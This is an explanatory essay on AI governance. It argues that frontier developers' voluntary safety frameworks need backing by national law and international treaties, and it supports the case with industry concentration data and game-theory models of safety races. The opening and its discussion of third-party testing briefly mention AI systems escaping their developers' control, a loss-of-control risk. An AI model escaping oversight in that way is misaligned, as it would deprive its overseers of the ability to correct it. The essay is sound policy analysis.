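# Why a Few AI Companies Cannot Set Safety Standards Alone, and the Case for Laws and Treaties

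## What the argument says and the terms it uses

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. Each writes its own safety rules, and none can make its rivals follow them. Many researchers, officials and company leaders therefore conclude that governments must write safety standards into law, and that countries must bind one another by treaty, as they did with nuclear weapons. They worry about dangers ranging from AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons to systems that escape their developers' control.

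By early December 2026 the argument had reached the US Congress. The heads of six companies had signed an accord on AI with President Donald Trump in September, but it is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Lawmakers were circulating bills for binding rules, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human-level intelligence). A new group called Irreplaceable had begun a campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. Trump has objected to anything that might hold back an industry he considers critical to global competition. In November nine states and nine companies, but not the United States or China, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), agreeing that no state, company or international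 organisation can manage all the risks alone.

### The terms

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains such models. Training is an automated process that sets a model's hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights, so engineers do not write its behaviour line by line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) stresses that, as a result, nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training. Claims about a model's safety therefore rely heavily on tests, and much of the dispute over standards is about who runs the tests and what happens after a bad result.

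*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It appeals to rule-makers because a developer can estimate it in advance, whereas a model's capabilities become known only once the model exists. A *threshold* is a level of compute, or of some other measured quantity, above which a rule applies. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to stop the development of superintelligence, propose two thresholds: authorities would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the proposal would forbid training either model again.

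Compute is only a proxy for danger, and the relation between the two changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and would then fall below the monitored range.

A *safety framework* is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. It lists extra safeguards that Anthropic must introduce as its models reach specified levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic set these requirements itself and can change them. *Codification*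 would remove that freedom by turning the voluntary practice into a legal duty, with a supervisor and a penalty for noncompliance.

### The premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Few companies build frontier models.
2. Competition penalises whichever of them is more careful than the rest.
3. No company has authority over another.
4. A state can bind the companies within its reach.
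5. No state can bind another without its consent.
6. So rules common to all frontier developers need both national law and agreement between states.

The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that are not among the five premises. The first is that frontier developers are based in several countries, or soon will be. If they were all in one country, that country's law would be enough. The second is that common rules are worth having. Someone who expects regulation to do more harm than good can accept all five premises and still not want a treaty.

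Only a few companies build frontier models now, but that could change. The main reason to expect this is open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights, letting others run and alter the models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap by July 2026 and spreading advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government. If dozens of groups could train or adapt a model near the frontier, a law aimed at a handful of developers would miss most of them.

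Much testimony supports the premise about competition. In July 2026 some 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It says that each company, and each country, is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios likened their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better for itself by pressing on, although both would be safer if both held back. But the signatories have a stake in the matter. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky replied, "They could just stop", in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and other critics suspect that the large companies want rules to protect them from smaller competitors. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, blamed the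 conduct of Anthropic and OpenAI themselves, saying in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that neither was acting responsibly.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), claims that competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. He still grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". A developer that delayed its models for safety more than once and kept its customers, staff and investors would seriously weaken the premise. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead at many points, though this is the company's own account. He adds that the strategy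 works best for whoever is ahead.

No company has legal authority over its rivals, but companies might create some by agreement. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the July letter but would still prefer that developers design the mechanisms voluntarily before the US government steps in. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws have also called on developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). A private agreement with penalties that held under commercial pressure would count against the premise. However, rivals who agree to slow down together may violate antitrust law. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will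 require government support.

A state's legal power over the companies on its soil appears secure, but the state may lack the speed and knowledge to use it well. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. Regulators also often lack the information they need to weigh complicated trade-offs, as Amodei acknowledges in *Policy on the AI Exponential* while arguing for regulation. And companies can comply in form only. Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it, and he worries that a developer could easily game a mandatory risk report. Statutes that left training and testing unchanged would be stronger evidence against the premise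 that states can control these companies than an absence of statutes, which shows only that nobody has tried.

The claim that no state can bind another without its consent is close to a definition of sovereignty, so evidence is unlikely to refute it, though evidence could show that it matters less. A state with no authority over a rival may still control the rival's supply of chips, and Scher and colleagues rely on export controls and sanctions against states that stay outside their treaty. The length of the leading state's advantage also matters, because the longer it is, the more that state can do by itself and the less urgent a treaty becomes. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows.

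### From company policy to treaty

A rule might require an outside evaluator to test every new frontier model for how useful it would be in cyberattacks. Such a rule can be set at any of five levels, and its force is different at each.

| Rung | Whom it binds | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | The company's own staff | The company's managers and board |
| Public promise | The company, but only by its reputation | Customers, employees and investors, by leaving; a court only if the breach also breaks some law |
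| Industry standard | The companies that adopt it | The other members, by expulsion; a court only if a contract or a law requires the standard |
| Statute | Every company in the state's jurisdiction that meets the law's threshold | A regulator or court, by a fine or an order |
| Treaty | The states that have joined | The other parties, by sanctions or by withdrawing benefits |

A treaty ordinarily applies to companies only through the laws of the states that join it. The argument is therefore for both treaties and national statutes.

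Declarations fall between promises and statutes. The states and companies that signed a declaration in Paris committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, but the text contains no penalty for falling short. The call by more than twenty political leaders in September 2026 for control of frontier AI is no more binding, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out.

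Rules with the same legal standing can differ in how much they demand. The transparency laws that Anthropic supported in California, New York and Illinois are based on the idea that developers should disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. Amodei now wants a law modeled on aviation law. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the release of a model that failed. Both kinds of law would bind developers, but a company with poor precautions could comply with a law that required only disclosure by describing them honestly.

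### Races between companies and between states

A *race to the bottom* is competition between companies in which each lowers its safety effort because its rivals might do so. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that companies are racing for market share and investors' cash, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. An *arms race* is rivalry between states in which each builds up a capability because the other does. People in the debate often don't distinguish between the two. For example, one OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter wrote of an "international race to the bottom".

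Races between companies and races between states need different remedies. A government can impose the same delay on every company in its country, so that none loses ground to a domestic rival, but no higher authority can do this for states. A law that eases the commercial race at home may also look like a handicap against other countries. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American developers paced themselves. Governments have so far talked in much the same way. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump answered Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

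### Treaties that set standards and treaties that limit development

A *standards treaty* would require each state that joins to hold its developers to common requirements, such as tests before release, access for independent evaluators and reports of serious incidents. A *limitation treaty* would cap or forbid AI development itself, so it could stop a company from training a more powerful model even if the company had passed every test.

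The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP for careful and careless developers alike. It would also restrict research, since better algorithms would otherwise raise capabilities without any extra compute. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues reject standards as a substitute because they think nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, an inspector would have no adequate test to apply.

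Amodei asks for legislation and for coordination with China on safety, yet he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. Thezvi replies that the first reason would not apply to a pause that included every relevant party, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would accept such a pause. This seems a fair demand, because better verification might persuade someone who thinks a halt is infeasible, but not someone who would oppose a halt even if everyone kept to it.

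"Pacing" does not fit neatly into either kind of treaty. Amodei defines it as making sure that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm this, which is a standard. His later principles for legislation include speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors, which would constrain even a developer with a perfect safety record. OpenAI wants an international organisation that could make it possible to slow frontier development "when needed", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The employees who signed the July letter asked for the tools to slow down but took no position on using them now.

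The nuclear comparison also does not settle the choice, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most states from having nuclear weapons but lets them have reactors. Amodei compares today's models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, but he accepts that later ones may resemble weaponizable nuclear materials and may then require harsher measures. His preference for standards is therefore a judgement about present systems, and he could revise it.

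### The main camps

Supporters of a halt by treaty, such as Scher and colleagues, want states to forbid the development of superintelligence until the world can manage its catastrophic risks. Supporters of common standards want shared requirements for testing and incident reporting while development continues. Among them, the leaders who signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) would also explore an international institution to verify compliance. Supporters of national law alone would regulate developers at home and leave other states to make their own choices. Supporters of company self-regulation trust developers to set and keep their own standards, or at least want them to try before governments act. Those who want to win the race think the greater danger is a rival state getting ahead.

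The first two camps can accept every premise and still disagree about what the agreement should contain. Advocates of self-regulation have to deny that caution puts companies at as great a competitive disadvantage as the argument assumes, or show that companies can enforce an agreement among themselves. Those who want to win the race often accept that no state can bind another, and see that as a reason to stay ahead.

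Some individuals hold more than one of these positions. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" at home while stressing competition abroad. Amodei wants laws, but because they take time, he also wants companies to set voluntary standards alongside them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also backs restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China. In their 2025 list of rival strategies, Scher and colleagues cited an essay he wrote in 2024 as an example of racing ahead while slowing opponents.

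## How few companies build frontier AI, and why

The argument for common rules starts from the claim that only a few companies build frontier models. The number depends on whether one measures by record-setting models, money, computing power or chipmaking equipment.

### Who has held the record

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch set the scale's arbitrary units by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

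Between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 1 September 2026, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held the record in Epoch AI's table. Of the 18 models that led the table, 13 came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google. GPT-4 led for about a year. Later models have led for a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The three companies compete hard. The lead passed from one company to another in nine of the 17 changes of leader, and OpenAI overtook its own model in the other eight.

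The top models' scores differ by less than the margins of error. Claude Fable 5 led on 1 September with 162.5 points to 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, but another edition of Epoch AI's data puts GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead.

### Spending and computing power

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026. Amazon forecasts about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). In the third quarter the four spent 84% more than a year earlier. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, for instance, accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent that quarter. SpaceX, which took over the AI developer xAI, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Financial Times figures cited in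 Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

Most of the money goes into data centres. In a September 2026 ranking by Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in operation was SpaceX's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. That is half the power of OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI estimates from incomplete records of chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It found that Google owned the most, thanks to chips of its own design. These figures use the usual measure of computing power, the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip.

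OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and Google and Meta use only some of theirs for frontier models, so the number of chips a company owns differs from the number it uses for this work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers use for research, training and serving customers. The estimates are highly uncertain. For example, the range for Google DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The table lists the central estimates with each developer's best score on the index. It also includes three Chinese developers, for which Epoch gives no usage estimate.

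| Developer | Country | Best-scoring model by 1 September 2026 | Index score | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 1.19 million |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 1.74 million |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | – |
| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 1.58 million |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | – |
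| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | US | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 0.62 million |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | – |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 1.00 million |

The five American developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The world had around 20 million by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so most AI compute was not used by these developers. Epoch expects that OpenAI and Anthropic may rapidly increase their share over the next few years.

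### A measure of concentration

Competition authorities summarise market shares with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared market shares in per cent:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and *n* companies of equal size score 10,000/*n*. Suppose five companies hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of a market. The index is then 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250, which is between the scores for four and five equal companies. Under the merger guidelines issued by the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission in 2023, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The threshold in the 2010 guidelines was 2,500, so the same market would have been only moderately concentrated.

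For frontier AI, the result depends heavily on how the market is defined. If we count only the five American developers and treat their shares of computing power as market shares, the index is about 2,220. Measured against all 20 million H100-equivalents in the world, the same five companies contribute only about 210 points. The first calculation leaves out every Chinese developer, and the second includes many chips that never train a frontier model. Neither uses sales, the usual basis for market shares. The index therefore supports the claim of high concentration only if the frontier is defined narrowly.

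### Why there are so few

Developing a model is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many people use the model. If a model cost $5 billion to develop (again an invented figure), that would be $50 per user with 100 million users but $5 per user with a billion. A company with few users must therefore charge each of them more or lose money.

The cost also goes well beyond the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and other research, so a newcomer that could afford one large run would still be unable to afford the experiments needed to work out what to train. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

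Even companies with enough money cannot always get chips on time. Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," said its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, quoted in Chittum (2026), *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Large buyers reserve supply with long contracts. Fitzgerald reports that Google had future purchase commitments of $924 billion at the end of September, for items including computing equipment, stock and energy. A start-up cannot sign contracts that large, and it cannot buy what the large buyers have already reserved.

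Electricity is another limit. OpenAI's computing fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI notes that chips account for only about half of the power a data centre draws, because cooling and other equipment use the rest. New power stations and grid connections can take years, which favours companies that already have sites.

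Specialised staff are also scarce, since few people have run training at this scale. But they can leave and take their knowledge with them. Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2025, released a model in July 2026 that matched GPT-5's score, about eleven months after GPT-5 came out. The shortage of staff looks like the easiest of these barriers to overcome for a company with enough money.

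Finally, revenue from one model helps to pay for the next. A better model brings in customers, and their payments finance more chips for training. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between research and serving its users.

For now, though, revenue covers less of the spending than this cycle suggests. By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest spenders' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Finance.ua reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and that Meta planned to sell $95 billion with support from the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. The expansion therefore depends on investors. If they stopped funding it, Google and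 Meta could rely on advertising revenue, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business, so a crash might leave even fewer developers than there are today.

### The supply chain

Developers also depend on a small number of suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses these machines to make most of the leading AI chips. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. A shortage at any of these companies limits how many chips can be finished, however much developers are willing to pay.

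Chip design is a little less concentrated. Nvidia and AMD sell to anyone who may legally buy, Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres, and Huawei supplies Chinese customers. Epoch AI estimates that chips from these five companies provide the vast majority of dedicated AI computing power. Cloud companies then install the chips and rent them out, sometimes to competitors. SpaceX, for example, competes with Anthropic and Google in building models but also rents computing capacity to both.

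Governments can use the narrow points in this chain to influence developers indirectly. For example, a state can restrict chip exports or require cloud companies to report very large training runs. A developer can move its headquarters more easily than it can find another source of advanced chips.

### How far behind the others are

Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, by an average of four months. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, a typical case, scored 157.3 when it came out in July 2026, a little over four months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed that level in March.

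Four months may understate the gap. The gap also averaged 8 points on the index, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year since September 2024. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. If that still holds, the best closed models can handle tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models can. Epoch also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to the tests, in which case the true gap is larger than the scores suggest.

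Three of the eight developers in the table are Chinese, and all three scored within eight points of the leader. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than Google's best model, although Google had released no new Gemini model outside its lighter Flash line since February. These results weaken the claim that only three companies matter, and they mean that American law alone could not cover all the developers near the frontier.

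Cheaper training is a stronger reason to doubt that high costs will keep the group small. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 149.7 in Epoch AI's data, almost the same as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. Epoch estimates that training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, nearly seven times as many, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Running models is also getting cheaper, and Meta expects its Muse models to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

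But the leading companies also benefit from better methods, and they can apply them to far more chips. Efficiency gains let more groups reach a fixed level of capability, but not necessarily the frontier, which keeps moving. There could still be only a few companies at the frontier for years, while dozens of others reach today's frontier level.

### What this means for rules

A rule aimed at a few companies would therefore work best on new capabilities. When a dangerous ability first appears, only one or two developers are likely to have it, and a regulator can require them to test and secure the model. On current evidence, a model that anyone can download may have a similar ability about four to seven months later. In that time, governments and others could fix vulnerable software or prepare defences against misuse, but the rule would not stop the ability from spreading unless it also covered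 developers who build it later.

A threshold based on training compute could miss those developers. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover GPT-5 and exempt DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though the two have almost equal scores. Lowering the threshold each year would bring in more companies, including many whose models pose little risk. A threshold based on measured capability would treat the two models alike, but it could apply only after training.

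Concentration makes the regulator's task easier in one respect. Inspectors can get to know five companies in detail, and an agreement among five involves ten pairs of companies that must trust each other, whereas an agreement among twenty involves 190. (Whether fewer rivals also take fewer risks is a separate question.)

Having so few companies also makes each one more powerful. Much of the expertise needed to judge a frontier model sits inside the companies that build them, so a regulator may come to depend on the companies it supervises for information and staff, which is one route to regulatory capture. Ordinary penalties also deter these companies less, since a fine of $10 million would equal 0.02% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing power in 2026. A regulator could instead threaten to suspend a model, but OpenAI serves around a billion people, and the more of them rely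 on its models for work, the harder it would be for any government to carry out the threat.

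## Why rivalry weakens safety in models and experiments

How careful a company is depends partly on how many rivals it has. It also depends on how much the company gains by cutting safety when its rivals are careful, and how much it loses by being careful when they are not. Game theory makes these two quantities explicit.

### Two companies, two choices

Suppose companies A and B can each take full precautions or skip some of them to release a model sooner. The payoffs below are invented, and each pair lists A's payoff first.

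| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts safety** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by cutting safety. If B cuts safety, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by cutting safety too. A therefore does better by cutting safety whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't help, because A still gains by cutting safety even if it is certain that B will be careful.

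Now suppose courts award damages of 2 against a company that skipped precautions its rival took. That company's payoff then falls from 4 to 2.

| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A cuts safety** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to be careful if B is careful, and to cut safety if B does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, a good one where both are careful and a bad one where both cut safety. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, caution is worth 3*p* to A and cutting safety is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). So A is careful only if *p* is above one half.

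The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by imposing a penalty. In the assurance game, reliable information about what the other company is doing may be enough. Whether AI companies could regulate themselves depends heavily on which game they are playing.

### A race with one winner

Real companies choose how much safety to give up, and some start ahead of others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models both features.

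In the model, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds safely, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

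Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Let *D* be the leader's capability minus the second team's, and *s* the leader's safety. To win, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Undercutting the leader therefore pays only if

*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* > *D*/*e*.

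So the leader can keep its safety as high as *D*/*e* without losing the race, up to the maximum of 1:

*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*), and the risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. For example, if *D* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.5 and the leader is completely safe, the second team can win with safety just under 0.9, which raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.9. The leader would then give up a little safety to get back in front, the second team would respond, and so on until the leader's safety reached 0.2. At that point the second team would have to go below 0.1 to win, and it already expects 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 from letting the leader win. The risk of disaster is now 80%. The leader expects 0.2 instead of the 1 it would have had if both teams had stayed fully safe, and the second team expects 0.1 instead of 0.5.

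The average risk depends on how close the top two teams are likely to be. If capabilities run from 0 to 1 and enmity (*e*) is 1, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team, which averages 1/(*n* + 1) among *n* teams. The average risk is therefore 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), or 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Halving enmity to 0.5 lowers these figures to 42% and 67%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. A higher µ also lowers the risk, because skill then matters more in the race and skimping on precautions matters less.

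Armstrong and colleagues do not model regulation, but a legal minimum for safety is easy to add. Suppose a law forbids safety below 0.5 in the example with *D* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.5. The second team can no longer undercut a leader whose safety is just under 0.6, so the risk falls from 80% to about 40%. If the law binds only the leader, the second team wins with safety just under 0.4, and the risk is about 60%. The one-sided rule still makes the race safer in this case, but the company that obeys it loses, so it has good reason to oppose the rule or move elsewhere.

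### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability µ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
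| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, safety is highest when teams know nothing about where they stand. Cutting safety a little only slightly improves such a team's chance of winning, and the team bears the extra risk whenever it would have won anyway. These two effects balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if that number is above 1. But a leader that knows a rival is close behind also knows that it must cut safety to stay ahead.

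The other two cases are harder to rank. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. With low enmity and a small µ, this can be more dangerous than full information, as the last row shows. Adding teams can sometimes reduce the risk, because a weak team is then less likely to win. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk with private information falls from 2.1% for two teams to 0.5% for five.

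This result concerns information about capability, so it is not an argument against disclosure in general. A regulator could publish a company's precautions while keeping its unreleased test results confidential. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder trust. Much of the information about capability is already public. The top AI systems are nearly tied, and in this model such a small lead would mean a high risk.

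However, the percentages are not forecasts. Nobody has measured *e* or µ for real companies, and the model's race has a single finish line, whereas the lead in AI keeps changing. Most importantly, the model assumes that safety can only slow a team down and never attracts customers.

### When companies copy success

Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams reach an equilibrium. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead assume that companies imitate whichever strategy has earned more, and ask which strategies spread.

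In the model, companies race in pairs over *W* rounds. Each pair shares revenue of 4 per round, and finishing first earns a prize *B*, typically 10,000. A safe company pays a cost of 1 per round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe company avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed *v*, typically 1.5, but with probability *r* it suffers a setback that wipes out everything it earned. A monitor may also catch it in any round, and it then earns nothing for that round. A company can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditional, meaning it starts safe and then copies its rival's last move.

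In a short race, the prize *B* matters far more than the revenue along the way. Two safe companies that finish in *W* rounds earn an average of *B*/2*W* each per round. Two unsafe companies finish *v* times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *r*, so they earn an average of (1 − *r*)*vB*/2*W*. Both companies therefore earn more on average by being safe if *r* is above 1 − 1/*v*.

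For safety to spread by imitation, *r* must be higher still, because an unsafe company that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. An unsafe company earns (1 − *r*)*vB*/*W* against a safe rival and half as much against an unsafe one. A safe company earns *B*/(2*W*) against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one. The sum of the two payoffs is higher for safe companies only if *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). At *v* = 1.5, this boundary is 78%, compared with 33% for the earlier one.

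| Risk of a setback | Better for the two companies | What spreads by imitation | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Slows a useful race |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Raises average payoffs |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little or none |

At a risk of 60%, for example, two unsafe companies earn 40% less than two safe ones would, yet unsafe development still spreads. Regulation helps in such cases. The middle range widens with more than two companies, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one that skips safety precautions and wins.

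Neither boundary depends on the chance of getting caught. Losing a round's revenue hardly matters when the prize is so large, and Han and colleagues find that this holds even if the company loses its revenue in every later round. To deter a company, a penalty would have to threaten the prize, for example by keeping the winning model off the market. This is a more precise reason to doubt that small fines would work than their size relative to a company's budget.

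In a long race, the revenue from each round matters more than the prize for winning, and safe strategies spread on their own. If setbacks are unlikely, companies may be so cautious that they earn less than they could, and close monitoring lowers their earnings further.

"Useful" has a narrow meaning here, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the racers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to the public. They test setbacks that all the racers share, but not ones that fall on outsiders. If a reckless company could help someone build a biological weapon, regulation would be worthwhile at risks well below 33%.

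### What makes cooperation easier

Some changes to a race make caution more attractive without any regulator. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, list five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely. Each corresponds to a number in the payoff tables:

- **High trust:** each company thinks the other will probably be careful (the probability *p*).
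- **Shared upside:** mutual caution pays well (the 3).
- **Low exposure:** a company that is careful alone loses little (the 0).
- **Low advantage:** a company that cuts safety alone gains little (the 4 in the first table, the 2 in the second).
- **Shared downside:** both do badly if both cut safety (the 1).

The conditions can partly substitute for one another. In the assurance game, a company needed to be more than 50% confident that its rival would be careful. If an arrangement such as a shared insurance fund raised the payoff of being careful alone from 0 to 0.5, the company would need to be only just over 33% confident. A company that visibly trusts its rival also gives the rival a reason to trust it in return.

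Repeated interaction also helps. Companies that expect to meet again can punish a rival for cutting safety by later cutting their own, and this threat can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game. But the threat works only if companies can see what their rivals do. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real cooperation comes in degrees and that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping its word. Very rapid progress would weaken the threat further, because one company might gain a decisive lead before anyone could respond.

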